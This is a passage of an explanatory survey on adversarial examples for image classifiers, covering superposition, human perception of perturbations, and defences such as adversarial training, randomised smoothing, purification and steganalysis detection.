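In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested a different explanation, that representing more features in a layer than it has outputs makes a network easier to attack. Many researchers think that a network represents a concept such as "fur" or "wheel" as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with $d$ outputs has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, so if it represents more than $d$ features, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition, as long as the network can still recover each feature approximately.

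If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, the layer's output is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. The network reads feature $j$ as

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i) .$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. Suppose a two-dimensional layer has five features spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If "dog" is absent and one of its neighbours has strength 1, the network's reading for "dog" is 0.31. Treating anything below 0.4 as zero removes this error, which works well if the two neighbours rarely occur together. An attacker can activate both, which raises the reading to 0.62 with no dog in the image. In a large network, hundreds of overlapping features can each add a little to the false reading.

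*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an artificial task. Each input number was evidence for one class, and the correct answer was the class with the most total evidence, so the researchers could check that a perturbation had not changed it. The network had to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. Perturbations found by an ordinary attack matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97.

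In a linear network like this one, the predicted perturbation is the gradient of the gap between two scores, so close agreement is not very surprising. A more informative result is that when the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the features no longer overlapped and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

Stevinson and colleagues also offer an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. When some inputs tend to occur together, networks with different starting weights arrange their features in similar ways. Attacks transferred 98% of the time when inputs were strongly related, but only 5% of the time when they were independent.

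For photographs, the researchers trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the labels. When an attack made the classifier label a truck as a car, it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps between label directions predicted. When the narrow layer represented CIFAR-10's ten classes in two dimensions, predicted and measured effects on classes other than the original and the target had a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. The two-dimensional network was only 58.7% accurate, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. Overlap among the label directions therefore explains attacks best in networks too inaccurate for practical use, and rather little in ordinary ones, though features in earlier layers may overlap too.

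Penalising large weights more heavily in training also produces this effect, even when the network is left at full width. When the researchers did this, the layer effectively used only 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to reconstruct 100 features after passing them through 20 units. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability to attack generally rose with it. Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from attacked inputs, reduced superposition.

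Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study ResNet18, an image classifier, because nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a full-size network. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that rewrite a layer's output as a few active features from a long list. They were more accurate at this for versions of ResNet18 trained to resist attacks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. A many-step attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

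The evidence from ResNet18 is much weaker than the evidence from the small networks, because the researchers could not change the superposition and observe the effect on robustness. An autoencoder might also reconstruct the outputs of resistant networks better because those outputs are simpler and vary in fewer directions. By Stevinson and colleagues' reasoning, fewer directions should mean more interference.

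Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it. The example of the faint texture above supports the second claim. A classifier that measures only that texture stores a single feature, so no features can overlap, but an attacker can still fool it.

The relabelling experiment doesn't settle which account is right. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations activate combinations of useful features that interfere with the target. If networks trained on similar photographs have features that overlap in similar ways, a new network could learn from those combinations too.

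### When "recognise" is the right word

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophy paper, asks whether the hidden patterns are real aspects of the world or artifacts. The answer affects what we can mean by saying that a classifier "recognises" a dog. We might mean only that it responds to a pattern that helps it pick out dogs in new photographs, even if people cannot see that pattern. A more demanding sense also requires the pattern to be useful for other purposes, and the results of Li and colleagues suggest that many hidden patterns would not be.

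A label-only attack alone doesn't show whether the classifier recognised features of the target class or was steered to its label. An ordinary attack usually adds some patterns of the target class, so a classifier that answers "dog" may have partly recognised a dog. Nakkiran's perturbations produce the same label almost entirely by steering. Testing the image on newly trained networks helps to distinguish the two, but transfer doesn't prove recognition, since networks whose features overlap in the same way can share a weakness. On the superposition account, the classifier may be detecting faint traces of many real features other than a dog, which together produce the label "dog".

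With feature matching, the layers after the match receive nearly the same vector as they would for the photograph of Max, so they recognise the payload about as fully as they ever do. The earlier layers turned a picture of a car into that vector, and they may have been responding to useful patterns, interference or accidents. A close match doesn't show which, because matches are also possible in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about dogs. The training set that Ilyas and colleagues made by matching shows that matched images carry useful patterns of the payload's category. Their test couldn't show whether the images also carry patterns peculiar to one photograph, and Yang and Zhou's results with CLIP are a reason not to assume they do.

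Universal perturbations are the most likely to contain something a classifier recognises, since Zhang and colleagues and Park and colleagues show that they can work without a cover image. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, treats them as a sign that classifiers rely on simple, brittle features of their training data. But in Park and colleagues' version of the relabelling experiment, a new network learned much less from universal perturbations than from single-image ones. A classifier that answers "sea lion" to a universal perturbation has probably recognised one of its own cues for sea lions, in a form so exaggerated that it carries little information about what sea lions look like.

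## Whether people really see nothing

Decoupling also depends on what people see, and most of the evidence on that so far is the researchers' own impression or a numerical similarity score. Papers often call a perturbation "imperceptible", which can mean any of four things:

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| People don't notice that the picture has changed | Mix perturbed and untouched pictures and ask which are which |
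| People can't identify the payload | Ask what is hidden, or offer the payload's label among others |
| People still give the cover's label | Ask what the picture shows |
| The perturbation has no influence on people's judgement | Make many people choose between pictures that differ only in their perturbations |

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Someone may notice that a photograph of a car is grainy without knowing that the grain makes a network answer "dog". A viewer who notices nothing may still lean very slightly towards "dog" when forced to guess.

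The tests also need different rules about guessing. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes an interface with a "Cannot tell" button next to ten class labels. Without that button, people who see nothing would pick the right label 10% of the time, which could be mistaken for slight recognition. A test of influence has to omit the button, because a very weak influence may appear only when people are guessing.

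### Noticing the change

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports a study in which 330 people judged whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, one untouched and four perturbed with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255. People almost always missed the smallest perturbations, but they caught most of those at 4/255 and over 80% of those at 8/255. Most attacks on commercial models use a budget of 16/255, twice the largest in the study.

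This was a demanding test of invisibility because the participants had seen examples of perturbed images, knew what to look for, and saw the same bird several times. People who aren't looking for a perturbation would probably notice less.

Other studies found lower rates. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that, in a test with photographs of faces, people were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and no better than chance at 4/255. Zhao and colleagues mixed 25 images made with M-Attack-V2, their attack on multimodal models, with 25 clean ones. People flagged 42% of the perturbed images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. These rates are hard to interpret without the share of clean images that people flagged by mistake, since someone who flags every image would catch all the perturbed ones. At 8/255, people also became worse at recognising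 the clean images, so some of the 27.4% was probably guesswork.

Zhao and colleagues then compared four attacks at the same budget of 16/255. Ten people each looked at 40 perturbed images, ten from each attack, and picked the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and about 30% from each version of M-Attack. Because each person had to pick half the images, these figures only rank the attacks and don't measure how often people would notice them. The large gap must come from the perturbation patterns, because all four attacks had the same budget.

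Whether people notice a perturbation also depends on whether they can see the original. In *Hide and Seek* (2022), most perturbed images were highly noticeable next to the untouched version. Without that comparison, the average detection rate was 62.2%. Detection was high for most attacks on images with a simple subject and a clean background.

### Why a pixel budget is only a stand-in

A budget limits the change to each pixel, regardless of the pixels around it. In a smooth sky, neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, so a change of 8 levels stands out. In grass, they already differ by much more, so the same change is hard to see.

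Structural similarity (SSIM) takes some of this into account. For a small patch of the cover and the same patch of the perturbed image, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu\mu' + C_1)\,(2c + C_2)}{(\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + C_1)\,(\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + C_2)} ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average brightness of the two patches, $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma'^2$ their variances, and $c$ their covariance. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the formula stable in flat or dark patches. Suppose the perturbation moves every pixel up or down by 8 levels in a pattern unrelated to the patch. The average brightness hardly changes, and the formula reduces to roughly

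$$\frac{2\sigma^2 + C_2}{2\sigma^2 + 8^2 + C_2} .$$

With the usual $C_2$ of 58.5, the structural similarity index (SSIM) is 0.51 for a patch of sky whose pixels have a standard deviation of 2 levels, and 0.98 for a patch of grass with a standard deviation of 40. The peak signal-to-noise ratio is about 30 decibels for both.

*Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) describes an attack that makes the perturbation harder to notice by restricting it to busy parts of a picture, such as grass.

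Neither the budget nor SSIM in this form accounts for how people view the picture. An image 256 pixels square, shown 15 centimetres wide and viewed from 61 centimetres, has pixels about 3.3 arcminutes across (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). Normal eyesight can resolve about one arcminute, so people can see single pixels if the contrast is high enough. If the same image is shown 3 centimetres wide at the same distance, each pixel is about 0.7 arcminutes across, and fine grain starts to blur together.

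Pixel distance can also misrepresent how much an image has changed to a human viewer. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation changes many pixel values but is almost invisible to people, and that removing a few important edges can alter what people see while changing few pixels.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) used a behavioural study to test whether p-norms, a family of distances that includes the largest pixel change and the overall size of the perturbation, fit human perception. None of them did, and neither did SSIM or distances between a network's feature vectors. The paper also surveyed 32 studies of attacks and found that 27 used p-norms, half of those because earlier papers had. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and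 colleagues (2019) also conclude that p-norms do not track human judgement, and they collected human ratings to test fifteen alternatives.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a more encouraging result for LPIPS, a measure that compares the outputs of several layers of a network for the two images. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with how easily people noticed the change. A measure can predict how visible an attack is on average and still be wrong about individual images, so this result does not necessarily contradict the poor one for feature vectors.

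Some papers set a threshold for imperceptibility. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* treats a change as imperceptible if the signal-to-noise ratio is above 40 decibels and SSIM is above 0.985. The examples that Jia and colleagues measured are far below both values, so people who compared them with the originals would probably notice a difference. Meeting the thresholds wouldn't prove much, though, because SSIM did so poorly in the behavioural study.

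### Guessing the machine's answer

People can often work out how a network classified a strange picture. In eight experiments with 1,800 people, Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess the answers. Many of the images had no cover image and consisted only of patterns or coloured static that an evolutionary algorithm had adjusted until a network confidently classified them as "bagel" or "centipede".

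Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people did better than chance. In a reply, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated how often people actually gave the network's answer:

| Images | Options | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, with one random wrong label | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
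| Patterns, with the network's second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, with all the labels | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered area | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an added texture | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The percentage of participants who count as agreeing with the network can be very different from the percentage of images on which they match it. With 48 labels, a person who matched the network on only two of 48 images counted as agreeing with it. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants matched the network on even half of the images.

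Dujmović and colleagues also suspected that people were ruling out labels by colour or rough shape. One image that the network labelled "volcano" showed a glowing orange curve. Most random labels are easy to reject for such a picture, so they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives instead. Over ten images, agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random labels to 28.5% with these closer ones, where guessing would give 25%. For static-like images that they made with a standard gradient attack, agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above it for any single image.

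Both papers are partly right, since people do beat chance but seem to do so largely by ruling out bad options. The average agreement is therefore the better guide to how much they can tell from the images.

Neither result is good evidence about invisible payloads, because many of these images were visibly odd. Even those made from a recognisable picture had obvious changes. The digits had up to 14% of their pixels altered, and the altered areas in the photographs sometimes looked like miniature versions of the target. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that people could see a gibbon in Goodfellow and colleagues' photograph of a panda, which a network labelled "gibbon" after a tiny change to every pixel.

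Quiring and colleagues' study of image scaling, in which participants could pick the payload's class, comes closest to a direct test of a hidden photograph. But scaling attacks write the payload's own pixel values into the picture. A fair test of feature matching would show people the perturbed car and ask them to pick Max out of several dogs, with "can't tell" as an option.

### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether a perturbation could change how people label a photograph. They perturbed each photograph to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. They limited the change in any pixel value to 32 out of 255, so that the perturbation would be noticeable but too small to change how a person with enough time would label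 the picture.

The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of black-and-white patterns that cut short further processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Photographs perturbed towards the wrong class caused more errors than clean ones. For cats and dogs, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the perturbed photographs.

Any visible noise might make a picture harder to recognise, so as a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. Flipping kept the perturbation's strength and texture but almost eliminated its effect on two networks that they had not used to make it. People made fewer errors with the flipped perturbations than with the original ones, though 13 of the 35 people in the cat and dog test did not.

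In another test, now with a perturbation budget of 40/255, both of the answers people could choose were wrong. For example, they might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". People chose the target class more than half the time in all three groups of classes, which loss of detail alone wouldn't explain.

The effect was small. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report the main experiment again in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and estimate that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control (95% confidence interval). They also gave 50 people unlimited time to tell perturbed cats from dogs, and errors were still slightly higher than in the control (13.5% against 8.9%). This leaves open the possibility that such large perturbations partly work by covering up useful details.

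### A small bias with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then used much smaller budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels out of 255. People saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked, and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" The original photograph couldn't guide the answer, because it was the same in both. The table shows how far people's choices moved from an even split in the direction the networks predicted, averaged over the four budgets:

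| The two versions | People | Shift above 50% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like for the networks, and the same cat made less so | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| An image of something else perturbed towards "cat", and the same image with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| An image perturbed towards "cat", and the same image perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

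(Cats and trucks are examples of the several classes used.) The bias grew with the budget but was already reliable at 2/255. At that budget in the last experiment, people chose the predicted image 52% of the time, and a network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. People would score 52% if the perturbation decided 4% of their choices and a coin toss decided the rest. For the network, the equivalent share is about 71%.

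A shift of two points is too small to detect in one person and becomes clear only over thousands of answers. Each participant answered 96 real questions, or 24 per budget if they were evenly divided, and chance alone would typically move a score based on 24 answers by about ten points.

Some of these results have simpler explanations. An attack towards "cat" might just sharpen a photograph of a cat. A mirrored perturbation might be less visible than the original, so people could be choosing the more distorted picture. The comparison between "cat" and "truck" is the most convincing, because the researchers asked about both classes and people's choices changed with the question. If people always preferred the more distorted image, they would choose the same one for either question, and the bias would cancel out. Veerabadran and colleagues also measured visibility with a version of SSIM and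 found no evidence that more visible perturbations had a stronger effect.

People made few errors when they only had to name what a single perturbed image showed, even at 16/255. Elsayed and Mozer, two of the researchers, write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024) that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. So a bias of this size could exist even if nobody saw a cat in the picture. But it shows that human and machine judgements are not completely independent, at least for perturbations of this kind.

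The researchers aimed these perturbations at labels, not payload images. They also made the perturbations work on six networks at once and survive rotation and resizing, which probably favours patterns that both people and networks respond to. A perturbation that matches one photograph's features in one network might influence people less, or not at all.

Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. That fits Ilyas and colleagues' view that perturbations contain useful patterns, but it suggests people don't ignore those patterns entirely. When asked which perturbations looked more like the target, people also preferred those made with vision transformers to those made with convolutional networks. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people's preferences correlated weakly with the difference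 in edges.

### Perturbations from robust networks

The bias becomes very large when the perturbation comes from a robust network, one trained on attacked images. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people the perturbed images for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. They limited the overall size of the perturbation to 30, which is a typical change of about 20 levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

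At that size, perturbations from an ordinary network had little effect on people. With perturbations from a robust network of the same design, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the perturbations were aimed at a chosen animal, people named that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same size limit, did not have this effect. The results were much the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

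People shown these images stop giving the cover image's label and often agree with the network about the new one, so the images don't decouple the network's answer from people's. *L-WISE* (2024) uses the same kind of perturbation in reverse, to make pictures easier for people to categorise.

Models that predict brain activity show a similar contrast. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used perturbations that were too faint to notice in a small pilot test. These drastically changed the brain responses predicted by models built on ordinary networks, but had much less effect on the predictions of models built on robust networks. The study did not measure how real brains respond to the perturbed images, so the faint perturbations may well have no effect on people.

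Robust networks still don't classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed; one might answer "lion" and the other "race car". The pictures had no cover image or hidden perturbation. Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of answers, while a person's answer matched the majority view of the other participants at least 85% of the time.

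The average over the four classifiers had to be about 50%, because whenever a person picks one of the two labels, one classifier matches that choice and the other does not. The informative result is that none of the four did clearly better than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested on the same pictures but had not used to make them. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that were better at resisting attacks did not agree with people noticeably more often.

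## Tying the decision back to the visible image

A classifier that resists attacks can still disagree with people about what a picture shows. Most defences therefore aim at something narrower. If a picture still looks like a car, the classifier should answer "car", or at least not answer "dog". A defender can train the network to rely on things people can see, prove that small changes can't alter the label, clean the image first, or detect the perturbation and reject the picture. (Safe resizing deals with the separate case in which the model receives a different picture from the person.)

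### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training attacks the network throughout its training. With $\theta$ for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x + r),\, y\big)\Big] ,$$

where $\|r\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the trainer's. For each batch of photographs, the program finds perturbations that raise the error, then adjusts the weights to lower the error on the perturbed photographs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten attack steps per batch, which makes each training step about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one.

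In the earlier example, a faint texture had a strength of +0.01 in dogs and −0.01 in cars. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the inner attack can turn +0.01 into −0.021. The texture then points to the wrong class during training, so the network does better by ignoring it. The network can safely rely only on cues that the budget can't reverse, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. An attack on the trained network has to change those cues, so a perturbation strong enough to produce "dog" tends to add something doglike. This probably explains why people often named the target animal when Gaziv and colleagues showed them perturbations from robust networks.

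The same thing happens with feature matching. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) altered a cover photograph to match the feature vector of a payload photograph, using two versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network. On the ordinary version, the result still looked much like the cover. On the adversarially trained version, with no limit on the perturbation, it looked like the payload. When they limited the perturbation's overall size, they couldn't get close to the payload's vector until the limit was far larger than the one used in training. Some of the payload's features were visible even at small limits. The evidence on appearance is example images, not a study of viewers, but the distances between feature vectors were measured, and they suggest that a close match on an adversarially trained network requires a visible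 payload.

Adversarial training also covers universal perturbations within the same budget. For any single pattern $r$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x + r), y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|r'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x + r'), y\big)\Big] ,$$

because an attacker who can choose a new perturbation for every cover does at least as much damage as one who must reuse the same pattern.

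### How robust the best classifiers are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the most robust entries as of July 2026:

| Pictures | Budget | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
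| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All three entries date from 2024 and use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's features. The figures may be slightly too high, because an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered the CIFAR-100 result to 42.25% and could lower the other two as well.

The leaderboard also doesn't include the best result on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images.

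Robust classifiers are less accurate on unaltered images. The best ordinary classifiers in Bunzel's comparison reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, about 6 and 12 points above the robust ones. Part of that gap comes from the ordinary classifiers' better designs. On average, all the robust ImageNet classifiers on the leaderboard were 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design.

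In these figures, any wrong answer counts as a failure. An attacker with a payload needs one particular answer out of 1,000, so the ImageNet figure understates the protection against payloads at 4/255. But attacks on commercial models mostly use a budget of 16/255, and training a network to resist perturbations of 4/255 doesn't guarantee that it will resist larger ones.

Even a perfect classifier probably couldn't reach 100% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks and fitted a formula for the error,

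$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E ,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but $E$ remains. With ideal training images, they predict that accuracy would level off near 90%. Getting there would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors available in 2024, assuming no improvement in training methods.

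To find out why, they examined the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which an attack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled them. The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four raters, or one confident person, gave the original label. Under this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of those, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network, because the picture now seemed to show something else. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

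Three raters from the research team is a very small sample, and 32-by-32-pixel images are hard to recognize even before an attack. But the raters did much better on the same images before the attack, so the perturbations must have changed what people saw. If a classifier answers "deer" and people also see a deer, the attack has not separated the classifier's decision from what people see, even though the benchmark counts the answer as an error.

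Adversarial training also affects a classifier's decisions only on images close to natural photographs. Reznik and colleagues point out that it gives no direct guidance on where class boundaries should lie further from those photographs. This may be why robust classifiers often disagreed with people even about generated pictures that all ten viewers labelled the same way.

### A radius within which the answer can't change

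Robust accuracy depends on how good the known attacks are. Randomised smoothing, in the form that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues gave it in 2019, provides a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh random noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every pixel value.
2. Classify each copy, preferably with a network trained on noisy pictures.
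3. Answer with the most common label.
4. From the counts, calculate a value $p$ that the label's true share almost certainly exceeds.

If $p$ is above one half, no perturbation with an overall size below

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the majority answer. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the average below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels 9,930 of 10,000 noisy copies "car". With 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least 99%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.33$, the radius is about 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

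The formula comes from the worst case. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies in one direction. At worst, the 1% of copies not labelled "car" all lie in that direction, beyond a flat boundary 1.16 (2.33 standard deviations) from the centre of the cloud. A shift of 1.16 then moves the centre onto the boundary, and the share labelled "car" falls to one half. After any smaller shift, "car" still has a majority.

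A radius of 1.16 is tiny for a picture 224 pixels square. Overall size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and with 150,528 values an equal change to each can be only

$$\frac{1.16}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.003 ,$$

or about three quarters of one level out of 255. A perturbation that uses the full 4/255 at every value has a size of 6.1, and one that uses 16/255 has a size of 24.3. Two unrelated photographs are much further apart still. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.23, the typical distance between two such photographs is 0.23 × √2 × 388, or about 126, more than 100 times the radius.

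Classifying more copies helps very little. Even if the classifier labelled 100,000 out of 100,000 copies "car", the radius would be only 1.9, because $\Phi^{-1}$ grows very slowly as $p$ approaches 1. Adding more noise raises the radius in proportion, as long as the classifier can still recognise the car. At $\sigma = 0.5$, one standard deviation already covers half the range from black to white.

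The guarantee applies to label-only, feature-matched and universal perturbations, since only their size matters. But it covers only the label, not the feature vectors, so an image could still match the payload at an inner layer. It also doesn't certify that the label is correct. If an attacker uses a perturbation of size 15, the smoothed classifier may label the perturbed image "dog" with a fairly large certified radius. The defender then knows only that images within that radius are also labeled "dog", and the original car image is outside that radius.

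### Cleaning the image first

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, which is usually larger for finer patterns. If the step is 40 and a perturbation adds a fine pattern of strength 12 to a block that had none, the strength rounds to 0 and the pattern disappears. Median filters and blurs work more directly, by smoothing out differences between neighbouring pixels.

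These methods should work best against universal perturbations for convolutional networks, because those perturbations are mostly fine detail. They are less promising for transformers, where attacks also use coarse structure. Salman and colleagues added random noise to feature-matched images and found that these can be fragile too. On commercial multimodal models, a light blur worked far better than JPEG compression.

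An attacker who knows about the cleaning can plan for it. In the JPEG example, raising the pattern's strength from 12 to 21 makes the program round it up to 40, so compression nearly doubles the pattern. Rounding also makes the defence look safer than it is, because its slope is zero almost everywhere, which gives an ordinary gradient attack no direction to follow. Wiyatno and colleagues call this gradient masking. Attackers can overcome it by ignoring the rounding when they calculate gradients. Several defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on gradient masking, and other researchers broke them soon after they were accepted.

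Diffusion-based purification cleans the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing a little noise at a time. The defender adds a moderate amount of noise to the received image, uses the model to remove it, and classifies the result. The perturbation survives if the defender adds too little noise, but too much may turn the car into a different car or something else.

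Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 hides a change of 8/255 in any single pixel, because it is eight times as large, but it doesn't hide the pattern as a whole. In a picture 224 pixels square, a perturbation that changes every color value by the full 8/255 has an overall size of 12.2, or about 49 standard deviations of the noise along the perturbation's direction. A program given the pattern could still find it easily. Purification therefore depends on the diffusion model removing the pattern along with the noise when it rebuilds the picture.

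A fair test has to let the attacker search for patterns that the diffusion model keeps. To do this, the attacker must calculate gradients through all the denoising steps and average them over many draws of noise, which takes a lot of memory and computing time. A weak result for the attacker may only mean that the attack was too difficult to run properly. RobustBench cautions that defences with randomness or an optimisation loop often only hinder gradient attacks, though it makes exceptions for provable methods such as Cohen's.

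### Looking for traces of the perturbation

A detector only has to flag that something is wrong with an image, not recover the right label. But attackers can adapt to detectors too. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) cites a detector that caught 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10 until a later attack cut its detection rate to under 2%.

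Steganalysis is the detection of hidden messages in pictures. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are related in regular ways, and even a faint added pattern can disturb those relations. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, trained SRNet, a strong steganalysis network, on 15,651 photographs and their attacked versions. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, SRNet detected 93.3% of images from an attack not used in training. The attack fooled the classifier 88% of the time, but both the classifier and the detector only 5.9% of the time.

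The researchers then switched sides. An attack usually produces fractional pixel values, and somebody has to round them to whole numbers before saving the picture. They chose the rounding to be hard to detect. If $\ell_i$ is the change to pixel value $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is the estimated natural variation there, one version minimises

$$\sum_i \frac{\ell_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

while keeping the classifier's answer wrong. Where $\sigma_i$ is 2, as it might be in a clear sky, changing a value by 3 levels costs 2.25. Where it is 10, as in grass, the same change costs 0.09. The perturbation therefore moves into textured areas. The most effective version, GINA, also makes changes cheaper when they go in the same direction as those already made nearby and in the other colour channels.

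| Rounding method | Fooled the classifier | Typical change, levels out of 255 | Caught by SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.0% | 0.2 | 93.3% |
| HILL (avoids smooth areas) | 88.8% | 0.3 | 85.5% |
| MiPod (the formula above) | 88.2% | 0.3 | 82.6% |
| GINA | 88.2% | 0.6 | 20.7% |

With GINA, the attacker fools both the classifier and the detector 69.9% of the time. The perturbation is nearly three times as large as with ordinary rounding but harder to detect, which is another reason not to judge how well hidden a perturbation is by its size. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that hiding techniques help the attacker more than the defender. That is a fair reading of their results, but they had not retrained SRNet on images rounded in these ways. Retraining could bring the detection rate back up, and the attacker could then adapt again.

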